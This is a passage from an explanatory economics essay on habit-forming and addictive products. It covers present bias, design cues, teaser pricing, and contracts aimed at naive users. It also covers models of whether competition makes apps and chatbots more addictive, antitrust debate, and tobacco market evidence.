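Most of this evidence comes from drugs that act strongly on the brain's dopamine system. Bernheim and Rangel allow that the chance of entering the hot mode may be zero for products that affect the brain less. The drug evidence doesn't establish whether a phone notification can produce a similar state, and it would be extreme to assume that app users in a hot mode always give in.

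### What a designer can change

A designer has little influence over how biased people are but a great deal over the situations in which they choose, most obviously through cues. Suppose that each unwanted session does a user 20 units of harm, and that she has a 30% chance of being triggered if she keeps an app's icon in view and a 10% chance if she puts her phone in a drawer. The drawer prevents 0.2 × 20 = 4 units of harm on average, so she will use it if the inconvenience is equivalent to 3 units. If notifications on her laptop raise the 10% chance to 20%, the drawer prevents only 2 units and she will stop using it. The notifications trigger more use and also make her give up a precaution that had been worthwhile. Sellers can apply this research deliberately. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, which models sudden changes in behaviour caused by cues, presents advertising as one of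 its uses.

Designers can also delay costs. In the first example, the session cost 12 in total. If the user bore half of that immediately, perhaps through a tedious login or a payment, the session would be worth 10 − 6 − 0.7 × 6 = −0.2, and she would skip it. If the designer moved the whole cost to later, the session would be worth 1.6, and she would accept. A user planning a day ahead would refuse both versions, because the total cost of 12 exceeds the benefit of 10 either way.

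Breaking a product into small pieces has a similar effect. *Just One More Clip*, a model of short videos, assumes that temptation lasts for a limited time and keeps moving to the next clip. With short clips, each decision covers less time than the temptation lasts. To illustrate, suppose each minute of video gives 1 unit of enjoyment now and causes 1.2 units of harm later, and only the first minute is tempting. With β = 0.7, a thirty-minute film is worth 1 + 0.7 × 29 − 0.7 × 36 = −3.9, so the viewer refuses it. A one-minute clip is worth 1 − 0.84 = 0.16, so she watches it. She then faces the same choice again, and after thirty clips she has spent the half hour she would have refused. A sophisticated viewer might foresee this and skip the first clip.

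Projection bias and inattention can let a product's pull grow without the user expecting it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* reviews research on other addictions, which finds that addictive behaviours often begin as casual or purposeful use. A designer could make a product mild at first and let its pull grow with use, so that new users have little warning. The designer could instead tell new users how much time similar people spend on it after six months. This would help people who misjudge their future wants, but it would do much less for someone with present bias who already knows what will happen and opens the app anyway.

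### Whose preferences should count?

A charge that corrects present bias favours the plan a person made in advance over the choice she makes in the moment. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, explains why this may be arbitrary. Someone might commit a year ahead to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen just to boast about it at a party tonight. Few people would think he should have to go through with it. A rule of favouring the earlier plan is also unstable if taken literally, because tomorrow's self will soon be the present self and have its own plans.

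The usual defence is that people judge better before temptation arrives. The Everest plan is a poor example because the boasting is itself an immediate reward. Gruber and Köszegi use the smoker's long-run preferences, which are the weights without β. Those preferences would also disregard the extra appeal of tonight's party.

They also have an argument for a tax that doesn't require choosing between the smoker's present and future selves. A small tax, if the government returns the revenue to smokers, makes the smoker better off by her own standards at every point in her life. She loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less today, because her last cigarette was barely worth it to her. The tax will also make her smoke less in future, which she already wants today. This is a strong argument for some tax, but it doesn't show how large the tax should be.

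Rejecting the earlier self's authority doesn't necessarily protect people from regulation, either. Rasmusen considers an imaginary bargain in which a later self pays an earlier one not to smoke. Suppose smoking gives 1 unit of pleasure now and does 1.5 units of harm a year later, and the interest rate is 10%. The later self would pay up to 1.5, which is worth about 1.36 today, more than the lost pleasure. If such a bargain is the standard, a ban could be an improvement even for people with no present bias, provided they can't borrow against future income. This standard would therefore permit more interference than Gruber and Köszegi's.

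Thomas Firey raised other objections in a Cato Institute magazine in 2002. He argued that a smoker may die in a car crash next year, so the future self the tax is meant to help may never exist. The model can account for this, because δ can include the chance of dying before the harm arrives. He also argued that later selves aren't always wiser. He wished he had invested his college beer money, but doubted he would have been better off without the social life. This is a fair warning about hindsight, but the case for the tax relies on what people want beforehand. Finally, he objected that even a wiser self has no right to overrule a free choice. Evidence about smokers' preferences can't refute this objection, because it is a moral claim.

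Surveys of smokers are relevant to whether people want help. *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (Gruber and Koszegi, 2002) reports that eight in ten American smokers say they would like to quit. According to Firey's summary, the economist Kip Viscusi suspects that smokers exaggerate this wish, and points out that few of them use programs to help them stop. Regret is also weak evidence of a mistake by itself, since people can regret a gamble that was reasonable when they took it.

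Commitment devices are more convincing evidence because people give something up to use them. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. A rational addict would have no use for it. Gruber and Koszegi also cite a study that linked higher cigarette taxes to higher reported well-being among smokers but not among other people. If smokers were already following their best plans, a tax should have made them worse off.

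Low demand for commitment devices could mean that few people have a self-control problem, as Viscusi's point about quitting programs suggests, or that many have one and are naive about it. A charge on use would help the second group but harm people without present bias. For example, a person without present bias gains 1 from a session that is worth 13 and costs 12, but a charge of 3.6 would make her give it up.

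The dispute is mostly about present bias. Projection bias and inattention are errors of prediction, so correcting them doesn't overrule anyone's preferences. Neither does correcting choices made in the hot mode. Rasmusen quotes Bernheim and Rangel's comparison with American visitors to London who get hurt because they look left before stepping into the road. Nobody concludes that these visitors prefer to look left, and one who was pulled back from a truck would be grateful.

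Gruber and Köszegi doubt that companies could reduce the need for a tax by selling commitment devices to people who want them. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, they argue, another could profit from a drug that relieved the pain for smokers who wanted a temporary way out. Similarly, one company might sell a screen-time limit for apps, and another might gain by helping users get around it.

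## How does a seller profit from a habit?

Sellers of habit-forming products can charge little at first and more once the habit has formed, which is a simpler way to profit than helping users get around their own limits. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) describe the general pattern in *Coordination and Lock-In*. Customers who find it hard to leave give a seller market power later, so firms compete for them beforehand with introductory offers and low "penetration" prices.

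Suppose a service costs 2 a period to supply. A new user would pay only 1 for it, so a seller that ignored the future would turn her away. But after one period she has the habit and will pay up to 9 rather than go without. If the seller gives her the first period free and charges 9 for the second, it loses 2 and then earns 9 − 2 = 7, for a total profit of 5.

An offer of this kind works best if the seller can tell new customers from old ones. In Rudanko's (2025) model of long-term customer relationships, sellers who can do this offer teaser prices, while sellers who have to charge everyone the same price hold temporary sales instead. An app with user accounts can easily limit a free trial to new customers, but a shop that sells cigarettes usually can't.

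### Why buyers fear being trapped

A user who foresees the later price may refuse even a free trial. Suppose that once hooked she would pay 9, of which 4 is for enjoyment and 5 is to avoid the discomfort of going without. If the seller charges 9, she will be 5 worse off in the second period than if she had never started, whether she pays or quits. The trial is worth only 1 to her, so she would join only if the seller paid her at least 4.

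The seller would do better to promise a second-period price of 2. The user would then gain 4 − 2 = 2 in that period, so she would pay up to 3 in the first, and the seller would make a profit of 1 without paying anyone to join. But once she is hooked, the seller can make 7 by breaking the promise. If nothing prevents the seller from doing so, she has no reason to believe the promise.

In *Price Setting in Forward-Looking Customer Markets*, Nakamura and Steinsson study pricing when customers form habits in individual goods. Firms want to promise low prices and later want to raise them, so they benefit from committing to a price that rarely changes. When customers have incomplete information about costs and demand, a firm does best by keeping its price at or below a cap. Nakamura and Steinsson use this result to explain why a product can have a rigid regular price and frequent sales.

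Such a promise is valuable only if buyers look ahead. Someone who doesn't expect to form a habit will take the free trial without the promise, so the seller has no reason to give up the 7.

### Habits for a brand and habits for a category

Now suppose several sellers compete and the habit is specific to one brand, perhaps because a chatbot remembers a user's past conversations and its rivals don't. Each new user is worth 7 in later profit to the seller that signs her up. Sellers will therefore cut the first price until that profit is gone, to 2 − 7 = −5. They pay her 5 to join and charge her 9 later. Over the two periods she pays 4, which is what it costs to serve her.

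The outcome is different if the habit is for the whole category, as with a smoker who needs nicotine but doesn't care about the brand. If competition holds the later price at 2, no seller profits from a hooked user, so no seller subsidizes new users and the first price is also 2.

A foresighted user gains 1 overall in either case. A user who doesn't foresee the habit would decline the service at a price of 2, because the first period is worth only 1 to her, but she would join if paid 5. Competition for brand-specific habits therefore draws in people who would otherwise have stayed away.

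Between these extremes, the value of recruiting a user depends on the number of sellers. Suppose four equal sellers keep the later price at 5. A hooked user then brings in a profit of 3, but the seller that recruited her makes only a quarter of the later sales on average, so recruiting her is worth 0.75 to that seller. A monopolist would make all the later sales and could charge 9, so it would profit as much from a category habit as from a brand habit.

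Cigarettes create both kinds of habit, addiction to smoking and loyalty to a particular product. *Curbing Habit Formation* (Pareschi and Lopez, 2023) separates the two using data from Uruguay, where cigarette taxes rose and fell and a 2009 rule banned firms from selling several products under one brand name. The rule forced about 40% of products off the market. Smokers who lost their usual product were still addicted but had no product to be loyal to, so their choices helped separate loyalty from addiction. Pareschi and Lopez estimate that current smokers would pay nearly twice the average price for any cigarette, and more than three times the average price to keep smoking their usual product.

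Philip Morris lost a larger share of its products than its rivals did. About a year later it brought back light cigarettes at very low prices. Its margin over tax fell from about 0.5–0.7 per pack to 0.10–0.25 in early 2010 and did not recover until about 2014. Three quarters of the drop came from tax rises that the company did not pass on to smokers. Its main rival sued it for predatory pricing, and Philip Morris replied that it had cut prices to win back lost market share. A higher court acquitted it in 2018.

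Ordinary prices also suggest that the firms were considering future profit. Pareschi and Lopez estimate that raising one product's price by 10% would reduce its sales by only about 9%. Revenue would stay about the same while costs fell, so a firm interested only in current profit would have charged more.

The estimates may overstate loyalty because the model leaves out some lasting differences in taste. A smoker who buys the same cigarettes every year may simply like them best. But if taste were the whole explanation, Philip Morris would have had little reason to sell so cheaply when it returned.

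Pareschi and Lopez also found that firms limited their price cuts, because taking a rival's customers would make that rival compete harder later. So rivals may not bid away all the future profit from a brand habit, though they do in the example.

### When prices can't fall below zero

In practice, few sellers could pay new users 5 to join, because people would sign up for the money and never use the service. If the lowest workable price is zero, a seller spends 2 on a new user's first period and makes 7 in the second. This leaves a profit of 5 per user, which rivals can't compete for by cutting the price further.

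These pricing models treat the product as fixed, so applying them to product design is an inference. Sellers are likely to spend some of the 5 on features that attract users, such as faster service or a more generous free version, and may also spend some on features that keep them. If a feature raises what a hooked user will pay from 9 to 10, it is worth up to 1 per user to the seller.

The full price in Becker and Murphy's model suggests that a foresighted user would want compensation for features that keep her using a service. A user who doesn't foresee the habit won't ask for any, so sellers may spend part of the subsidy that competition would have paid her in cash on strengthening her habit instead. Testing this inference requires a model like Ichihashi and Kim's, in which rivals choose how addictive to make their services.

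### Selling below cost in the long run

A low price can also be permanent. Driskill and McCafferty (2001), in *Monopoly and Oligopoly Provision of Addictive Goods*, added sellers with market power to Becker and Murphy's model of rational addicts. They found that, under some conditions, output settles above the efficient level and the price settles below marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Firms with market power normally sell too little at too high a price.

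Driskill (2014), in *Monopoly and oligopoly supply of a good with dynamic network externalities*, sets out the mechanism for products that become more valuable as more people own them. These products lead to a demand curve of the same form as in the addiction model. A firm that can't commit to future output sells up to the point where

price − marginal cost = αu − λ

Here u is the firm's output and α is how much the price falls when the firm sells one more unit, so αu is the revenue it loses on its other units. λ is how much an extra unit of accumulated demand adds to the firm's future profits. The price is above marginal cost when there is no habit, because λ is then zero, and falls below marginal cost when the habit is strong enough to make λ larger than αu.

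Suppose a firm's first unit costs 1 to make, its second costs 2, and so on. It can sell nine units at 9.50 each or ten at 9 each. Nine units bring in 85.50 and cost 45, for a profit of 40.50. Ten bring in 90 and cost 55, for a profit of 35. Selling the tenth unit, which costs 10 to make and sells for 9, therefore reduces today's profit by 5.50. The firm will still sell it if the extra habit adds more than 5.50 to later profits. It makes money overall because the earlier units are cheap to produce. In Driskill's model, too, the result requires marginal costs that rise with output.

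Driskill finds that a monopolist that can commit to future output sells more in the long run than one that can't. He and McCafferty also found that market power can hurt the firms that have it, and in Driskill's model an industry can make less profit as a monopoly than with several firms. This is likely because customers expect competition to keep later prices down, as a believable promise would, so they are more willing to start.

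These outcomes are possible, but they are not general predictions. Using an earlier definition of addiction, Murray (1984), in *Monopoly and competition in addictive markets*, found that a monopolist produces more of a beneficially addictive product, and less of a harmfully addictive one, than a seller that considers only current profit. A seller can also produce more than the efficient amount without tricking anyone. In Driskill and McCafferty's model, users foresee their habits and benefit from the low price, but some of what they use is worth less to them than it costs to make.

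### Charging for use that people don't expect

Sellers also profit from users who misjudge their own behaviour. In *Contract Design and Self Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) studied how firms design contracts for people with present bias. They call products that are enjoyable now but have drawbacks later "leisure goods". A naive person underestimates how much she will use them.

Suppose a user expects to have ten sessions a month on an app but will actually have fifteen. If the seller raises the price of a session by 10 cents, she will want $1 off the monthly fee, because she expects to pay the increase ten times. The seller collects it fifteen times, or $1.50, and gains 50 cents. She may skip a few sessions because of the higher price, but the seller loses nothing on those if it was charging only marginal cost for them. The seller therefore sets the price per session above marginal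 cost. It would gain nothing from this with a sophisticated user, who would correctly expect fifteen sessions and want $1.50 off the fee.

The argument reverses for products whose costs come before their benefits. A new gym member may expect to go ten times a month but go only four. If the gym cuts the price of a visit by 10 cents, it can add $1 to the membership fee and lose only 40 cents on visits. It therefore charges less than marginal cost for each visit.

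For both kinds of product, DellaVigna and Malmendier find that firms charge fees late in the contract and make it hard to switch, because customers underestimate how likely they are to renew. The model's predictions match contracts in several industries, including credit cards, gambling, health clubs and mobile phones. In their model, present bias makes consumers worse off only if they are naive about it.

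A high price per session also discourages use. In the earlier example of present bias, an immediate charge of 3.6 was enough to stop an unwanted session. A seller that charges by the session profits from use the customer didn't expect, but its price prevents some of that use. Under a flat fee, the seller earns nothing more from an extra session, and the price no longer discourages the customer from having one.

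### Cheap first units and expensive later ones

*Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) adds a habit that users don't fully foresee. In the model, a user signs a contract and then has two chances to buy a unit of the product. The contract sets a fixed fee and a separate price for each unit, and the seller can't change them later. Buying the first unit makes the user likely to value the second more, which Triviza treats as habit, and makes going without the second unpleasant, which she treats as addiction. Sophisticated users foresee these effects, while naive users expect smaller ones or none.

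A monopolist offers sophisticated users a two-part tariff, which is a fixed fee plus a constant price per unit. The seller sets the price per unit equal to the cost of supplying it, so the user buys whenever a unit is worth more to her than that cost. This makes the contract as valuable as possible, and the seller takes all of that value through the fixed fee.

Naive users get what Triviza calls a "bargain then rip-off" contract, with a fixed fee, a first unit priced below cost and a second priced above it. The seller can profit from a high second price because the user underestimates how likely she is to want the second unit. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance she will want it after buying the first, when the chance is really 60%. Raising the second price slightly, say by 0.10, then reduces the fee she will accept by 0.03 but brings in 0.06 on average.

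The seller discounts the first unit because the buyer looks ahead to prices. She knows that buying it means paying more for the next one, so she hesitates, and the discount offsets this. The pattern appears even if she is only slightly naive.

Many mobile phone contracts look like this, with a monthly fee, an allowance of cheap units and a high price beyond it. But Triviza notes that in other models, similar contracts arise because customers are overconfident in their forecasts of their use or lose track of it. So the contracts are consistent with naive habits but weak evidence of them.

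Whether the contract harms a naive user depends on the balance between habit and addiction. Suppose she expects the contract to be worth 10 to her after per-unit charges, so a monopolist sets the fixed fee at 10. If she is "mostly habit-forming", she mainly overlooks how much she will come to enjoy the product. The contract may really be worth 13, which leaves her 3 better off than she expected. The seller can't exploit her because she won't pay in advance for enjoyment she doesn't foresee. The people harmed are those who would have benefited but undervalue the contract and never sign. If she is "mostly addicted", she mainly overlooks how unpleasant it will be to go without the product. The contract may then be worth only 7, so she loses 3 by signing.

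A seller may not know which users are naive. Triviza finds that, for mostly habit-forming users, a monopolist can still offer both contracts and let people choose. Sophisticated users would want the naive users' contract, because its fee doesn't charge them for all the enjoyment they know they will get. To keep them from choosing it, the seller lowers the fee on the sophisticated users' contract and raises the unit prices on the naive users' contract. Having both types in the market therefore benefits sophisticated users and harms naive ones.

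Perfect competition doesn't remove the bargain-then-rip-off pattern, because it doesn't correct the user's mistake that makes the second unit profitable. Competing sellers offer the contract that looks best to users when they sign, as long as it covers the sellers' costs. Unit prices follow the same rule as under an informed monopolist, and only the fixed fee falls. Sophisticated users pay no fixed fee, and naive users get back, through a lower fee, the profit sellers expect from their later purchases.

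Triviza also considers banning these contracts, which would force sellers to charge one price for every unit. Under monopoly, the ban can help users who are mostly addicted and greatly underestimate their later use. Under perfect competition, she argues, it would make users worse off, because sellers could no longer offer such good terms. But the sellers in her model compete on the value users expect when they sign. Mostly addicted users overestimate that value, so the terms that look best to them may not leave them best off.

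## When does competition make a product more addictive?

Triviza models sellers that compete on price while the product stays the same, whereas Ichihashi and Kim model free services that compete through their design. They find that competition makes services more addictive when addictive features mostly shift users' time from one service to another, but can make them less addictive when those features mostly increase the total time users spend on services.

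### The model

A single user can join any of K services. Each service earns money in proportion to the attention she gives it, for instance from advertising. The services first choose their addictiveness, d, and the user sees what they have chosen. She then decides which services to join and how to divide her attention among them. She has at most A units of attention, and her payoff is

sum of u(a, d) over the services she joins − C(total attention)

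Here, a is the attention she gives a service, u is what she gets from it, and C is the value of what she gives up to use it, such as work or sleep. Her payoff is zero if she joins no service.

By Ichihashi and Kim's definition of addictiveness, a higher d lowers u but raises the marginal value of attention. One function with this property is

u(a, d) = 1 − e^(−(a − d))

Suppose attention is measured in hours a day, and the user spends 0.3 hours (18 minutes) on a service. Raising d from 0 to 0.1 lowers the value she gets from it from 0.26 to 0.18, but raises the value of further time from 0.74 to 0.82 an hour. In this function, d is also the time she has to spend before the service is worth anything to her, because u is zero when a = d.

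Ichihashi and Kim show how a habit could produce this pattern. A user comes to judge a service against what she is used to, so she needs more time on it for the same satisfaction. In their model, her long-run self decides whether to join, and her short-run self decides how long to stay. The model therefore suits someone who knows she will find a service hard to put down and may avoid it for that reason, but not someone who can join and then use it cautiously.

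Each service has a reason to raise d because doing so takes users' time from its rivals (business stealing). A user divides her time so that another minute is worth the same on every service she uses, so when one service raises its d, she shifts minutes to it from the others. But if d is too high, she is better off dropping the service and spending that time on the others. Ichihashi and Kim prove that in the only equilibrium, each service raises d until she would do just as well without it.

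### A worked example

Ichihashi and Kim plot a case in which each hour of attention lowers the user's utility by 0.5, so C(a) = 0.5a. The numbers below are calculated from their equations.

With a monopolist, the user stays until another minute is worth no more to her than the time it takes, which happens when e^(−(a − d)) = 0.5, or a = d + 0.69. Without addictive features (d = 0), she would like to spend 0.69 hours. If she has only 0.6 hours (A = 0.6), she already spends all of it, so the monopolist gains nothing from raising d and sets it at 0. The user's payoff is then 1 − e^(−0.6) − 0.3 = 0.151.

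Now suppose there are two rivals, and she spends 0.3 hours on each. If both start at d = 0 and one moves to 0.05, she shifts 0.025 hours to it and still wants to use both. The other has the same incentive. They stop raising d when she would do just as well by dropping one of them:

2 × [1 − e^(−(0.3 − d))] − 0.3 = 1 − e^(−(0.6 − d)) − 0.3

The left side is her payoff from using both, and the right side is her payoff from spending all 0.6 hours on one. Rearranging gives e^d = 1 / (2e^(−0.3) − e^(−0.6)) = 1.072, so d = 0.070, which means her first four minutes on each service are now worth nothing to her. Her payoff is 0.112, less than she got with the monopolist, even though she has twice as many services. The rivals gain nothing, since each still gets 0.3 hours.

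The result changes if she has a full hour (A = 1). She would not use all of it at d = 0, so the monopolist can get more of her time by raising d. It gets the whole hour when d + 0.69 = 1, or d = 0.307. Her payoff is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and she would stop using the product if d were any higher.

Two rivals can't go that far. If she dropped one, she would spend d + 0.69 hours on the other and get 0.153 − 0.5d. They therefore raise d only until

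2 × [1 − e^(−(0.5 − d))] − 0.5 = 0.153 − 0.5d

which gives d = 0.163 and a payoff of 0.072. In this example, the user is better off with the monopolist if she has less than about 0.81 hours, and with the rivals if she has more. From two hours upward, she gets nothing in either case.

Ichihashi and Kim explain that A can represent either a literal limit on the consumer's time or how far addictive features can prolong her total use. She may have free hours that she would not spend on apps, however many notifications they sent. In that case, as when she has no time left, a more addictive app can only take minutes from a rival.

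### Owners and rivals

In the comparison at A = 1, the user gains both a rival to turn to and a second service to enjoy. To separate these effects, Ichihashi and Kim compare rival firms to a single firm that offers the same services as a bundle.

In the example, the user is better off when one company owns both services. She would like to spend 1.39 hours on the two services at d = 0, so at A = 1 the owner already gets her whole hour and has no reason to raise d. Her payoff is 0.287, compared with 0.072 when rivals own the services. The benefit of competition at A = 1 therefore came from having a second service, and she would have gained more if the monopolist had owned both.

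Whether competition helps the user depends on how the cost of attention changes with each hour. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Ichihashi and Kim prove that when every hour costs the same and the user's benefit from a service depends on her attention minus the service's addictiveness (a − d), competition can help her only if it brings additional services. If each hour costs more than the last, competition can help even without additional services. In their example, the user is better off with a monopolist if she has less than 0.78 units of attention, and with many small rivals if she has more. Once she has at least one unit, her net benefit is zero with the monopolist and about 0.30 with the rivals.

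Leaving a service is more attractive when each extra hour on apps displaces something more important than the last. When a user drops one app, she has more time for sleep and work, so she gives up less by spending an extra half hour on another. If every hour displaced something equally important and she had plenty of time, dropping one app would not change the value of the others, and each service would have the same power over her as a monopolist. The first assumption seems more realistic, since a fifth hour of videos probably displaces something more important than the first did.

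The effect of competition also depends on the number of rivals. The draft holds the size of the market fixed, so two services together offer only what one did before. At A = 0.6, splitting the monopolist's service between two rivals raises d from 0 to about 0.21 and cuts the user's payoff from 0.151 to 0.025. Splitting it further lowers d, because each smaller service is easier to give up, but only to about 0.13. The user's payoff rises only to 0.075, about half of what she got from the monopolist.

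When new rivals bring additional services, attention becomes scarcer because more services share the same hours. Ichihashi and Kim show that with enough rivals, services are more addictive than a single owner would make them, however much attention the user has. This result requires the user's first moments on each service to be so valuable that she always wants to try another.

If the user can join only one service, competition instead drives d to 0. If both rivals had a positive d, either could win all her time by setting a slightly lower one, so they undercut each other, much as shops do on price. This table summarizes the results for the example.

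| Market | d when A = 0.6 | User's payoff when A = 0.6 | d when A = 1 | User's payoff when A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 0 | 0.151 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Two rivals, user can join both | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| Two services with one owner | 0 | 0.218 | 0 | 0.287 |
| Two rivals, user can join only one | 0 | 0.151 | 0 | 0.153 |

With two rivals, the user does better if she has to choose one of them, even though she loses access to the other.

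*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches a similar result for AI models whose providers have aims of their own. Each provider commits to rules for how its model will converse. The user sees the rules and picks the one model she expects to benefit her most. In equilibrium, she does nearly as well as she would with a model fully aligned with her aims.

Whether people use one AI product or several therefore matters, and it probably depends on how different the products are. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a second service is worth joining because it offers something new. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes work by Raghavan (2024), who found that competing generative models tend toward similar content, though stronger competition can counteract this. If two assistants are nearly interchangeable, a user has little reason to keep both, so the single-homing result may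 apply better. Companion chatbots with distinct personalities may be more like social media apps, which people use side by side. Both applications to AI are inferences from the model.

### When addictive features cost money

The result for monopoly has a weakness if services can raise d at no cost, as assumed so far. At A = 0.6, the monopolist gets all of the user's 0.6 hours at any d from 0 to about 0.24. Ichihashi and Kim assume that it picks the lowest. If it picked the highest, she would gain nothing from using the service, and competition would help her. The assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost something to build, because the monopolist then strictly prefers not to pay for them.

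Competition also becomes an arms race when raising d is costly. Suppose that at A = 0.6, each of two rivals can raise d from 0 to 0.06 at a cost of 0.01, and an hour of attention is worth 1 to them. If only one does so, it takes 0.03 hours from the other, for a net gain of 0.02. If both do, each still gets 0.3 hours but has spent 0.01, and the user's payoff falls from 0.218 to 0.127.

Both companies would make more money if they agreed to keep d at 0. Neither would want to do so alone, because that company would save 0.01 but lose 0.03 hours to the other. Ichihashi and Kim prove a general version of this result. When addictive features are expensive enough, rivals choose a higher d than a single owner would, no matter how much attention the user has. Capping every company's d at the single owner's level then raises all their profits and makes the user better off. Ichihashi and Kim suggest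 that companies might agree to let users hide the number of "likes" or to stop using infinite scrolling.

Rivals and a single owner weigh the cost of an addictive feature against different gains. A single owner pays for the feature only if it increases the total time users spend on its services. A rival also gains from time it takes from other firms, so it will pay for features that don't increase the total. When features are cheap and attention is plentiful, a single owner no longer has this reason to hold back. It makes its services more addictive until the user is about to leave, and competition can then help the user.

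### Features that people value

The model applies only to features that make a service less worth joining. Ichihashi and Kim also solve a version in which a feature raises both the value of a service and the time people want to spend on it, as a better search function might. Services then have reason to improve both to steal business from rivals and to be worth joining, and competition gives the user better services than a single owner would, however scarce her attention is.

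The same feature can belong to either case. Ichihashi and Kim describe a service that asks for personal data at sign-up and uses it to personalize what the user sees. Personalization makes each minute more valuable, but sharing the data has a privacy cost. The feature always counts as addictive in their sense if the privacy cost exceeds the most a user could gain from personalization. A chatbot's memory of past conversations might work similarly. If users gladly accept it, competition should improve it. If they would rather not be remembered but talk longer when they are, competition may give them more of it than they want.

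### What if users can't see the design?

In the model, the user sees d before she joins. Few people know this much about an app or a chatbot when they install it, and companies can change the design afterwards.

Suppose a user learns d only after joining. It follows from the model, though Ichihashi and Kim don't derive it, that raising d no longer deters new users, because they can't see it beforehand. Raising d still takes time from rivals, so each service raises it as far as cost and technology allow. A user who expects this may refuse to join, like the user who turned down a free trial because she feared the later price. A user who doesn't expect it will join and may end up worse off than if she had stayed away.

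A monopolist would still have no reason to raise d when attention is scarce, even if the user can't see the design. When attention is plentiful, hidden design lets a monopolist raise d further too. At A = 2, the monopolist in the example would raise d to 1.31 to get the user's full two hours, and her payoff would be −0.5. If she could see the design, d would stop at 0.307 and her payoff would be zero.

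Experience might restore some of the restraint, since people can leave a service they come to dislike and warn their friends. But by then they may have formed a habit, which makes leaving harder.

In their 2021 draft, Ichihashi and Kim also study a user who underestimates addictiveness. When a service's true addictiveness is d, she believes it is s × d, where s is between 0 and 1. The rivals then raise d to 1/s times the level they would choose for a fully informed user, so their services look exactly as addictive to her as they would if she understood them. At A = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the rivals set d at 0.139 instead of 0.070. She expects a payoff of 0.112 but gets about −0.003, so she would have done slightly better to join neither service. The monopolist still sets d = 0, because she spends all her time on its service anyway.

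Competition therefore does the most harm relative to monopoly when people underestimate addictive features and have no more time to give. Projection bias and inattention, which lead people to underestimate how their wants will change, would plausibly lower s.

An AI agent that compares services for the user might help, but it would need reliable information. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) models recommendations that draw on several platforms, each reporting what it can offer. When another platform enters, the user can gain only if its best item is better than the best one she already had. She may also lose, because platforms have reason to distort their reports. If nothing checks whether the reports are credible, it is an equilibrium for every platform to distort its reports as much as possible.

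### The antitrust view

Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein (2022), in *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*, are more optimistic about competition. They argue that social media is addictive and that some firms are more likely to compete by offering safer and better platforms when people have more choice. They want antitrust enforcement, and regulation that makes it easier for new firms to enter. An article in ProMarket (2020) makes the same case, comparing firms that offer safer platforms to Volvo in cars and Disney in family programming. Safety improvements may reduce advertising revenue, so a platform without rivals may have no reason to make them.

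Scott Morton and Dinielli made a related argument about Facebook in 2020, which Ichihashi and Kim quote. They argued that market power lets a company impose addictive design on its users. The monopolist at A = 1 fits this argument because it raises addictiveness, d, until any further increase would make the user leave.

Both sides agree that heavy use is a poor measure of success. Rosenquist and colleagues argue that courts, which often treat higher output as a sign that consumers are better off, should not do so for addictive products, since more OxyContin may help a patient recovering from surgery but harm someone addicted to it. They want courts to reject defences that show only that use has increased. Ichihashi and Kim's draft supports them on this point. When a market of fixed size already has at least two rivals, adding more leads the user to spend less time on the services and get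 more from them.

Economic models differ on whether competition makes platforms safer, and the answer depends mainly on how users respond. The antitrust view fits best when people can see how a service is designed and will leave a bad one. It also requires that addictive features can increase total use, because that gives a monopolist a strong reason to add them. These conditions may hold in a market with few rivals and a new kind of product that people haven't yet fitted into their day. The case for competition is stronger still if users pick a single service, or if services charge a fixed price instead of selling attention, because rivals in the model then add no addictive features (d = 0).

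Ichihashi and Kim's warning applies more to a mature market of free services. If people already spend as much time on their phones as they ever will and divide it among five apps, each app can grow only by taking time from the other four. Ichihashi and Kim leave it to future research to measure how people's time responds to particular features, so we can't tell from the model which description fits a given market.

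A safer competitor would also help some users more than others. Bhargava (2023), in *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, models a free, addictive platform and a rival that charges a fee and avoids addictive design. A share κ of users is drawn in by addictive features, and the rest dislike them. If the two platforms have equally good content, the free one keeps a share of users equal to

κ + p / (δa)

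where p is the rival's fee, a is the addictiveness of the free platform, and δ is how strongly people react to it. Suppose κ = 0.3, p = 0.2 and δ = 1. At a = 1, the free platform keeps half of all users. At a = 2, it keeps 40%. It loses people who dislike the design, but it never loses the 30% who respond to it, and they may be the people whom the design harms most. Bhargava also finds that the safer platform struggles when people want to be where everyone else is.

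When users who care about quality leave a platform, it can get worse for those who stay. In *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025), heavy advertising drives away the users who care most about quality. Because users produce the content, quality then falls and more of them leave. A platform that foresees this has a reason to limit its advertising. This effect should matter less for chatbots, whose users mostly don't depend on what other users write.

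Real monopolists may also behave worse than the one in Ichihashi and Kim's model. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) studies a single platform that earns money from advertising and relies on independent creators, who work harder if they expect a larger audience. Even without a rival, the platform shows viewers some content that is worth less to them than the attention it takes up. It does this because the promise of exposure leads to better content elsewhere, which attracts attention the platform can sell.

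It is also unclear how many companies have a monopoly on attention. *Attention Rivalry Among Online Platforms* argues that antitrust analysis should focus more on competition for attention and less on the products companies use to attract it. By this standard, a company with the only popular social network still competes with video apps and games. Breaking up the company might then add little restraint, because business stealing was already present, but it would give users more social networks to choose from.

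For the same reason, few mergers would create the kind of monopoly that helps users in the model. Ichihashi and Kim show in their draft that a merger can harm users if it leaves at least one rival. Suppose two of three equal services merge, and the new company requires users to take both of its services or neither. A user who refuses now loses two services instead of one, so the company can make both more addictive. The third service has to become less addictive to be worth joining, but the user is worse off overall. She is also worse off if more services merge into equal groups, such as four services into two pairs.

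## What did competition do in the tobacco market?

Tobacco has the longest record of companies competing to sell a habit-forming product. Some governments let foreign companies into closed cigarette markets or sold state tobacco factories, so researchers can compare smoking before and after. Lawsuits have also made millions of tobacco companies' internal documents public.

The models give conflicting predictions. Most smokers buy one brand at a time, and in Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition for users who each choose only one product drives addictiveness down to zero. Farrell and Klemperer's pattern suggests less restraint, because a hooked smoker is worth a lot to the company that recruits her, so rivals should cut prices and advertise to win new smokers.

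### What the makers controlled

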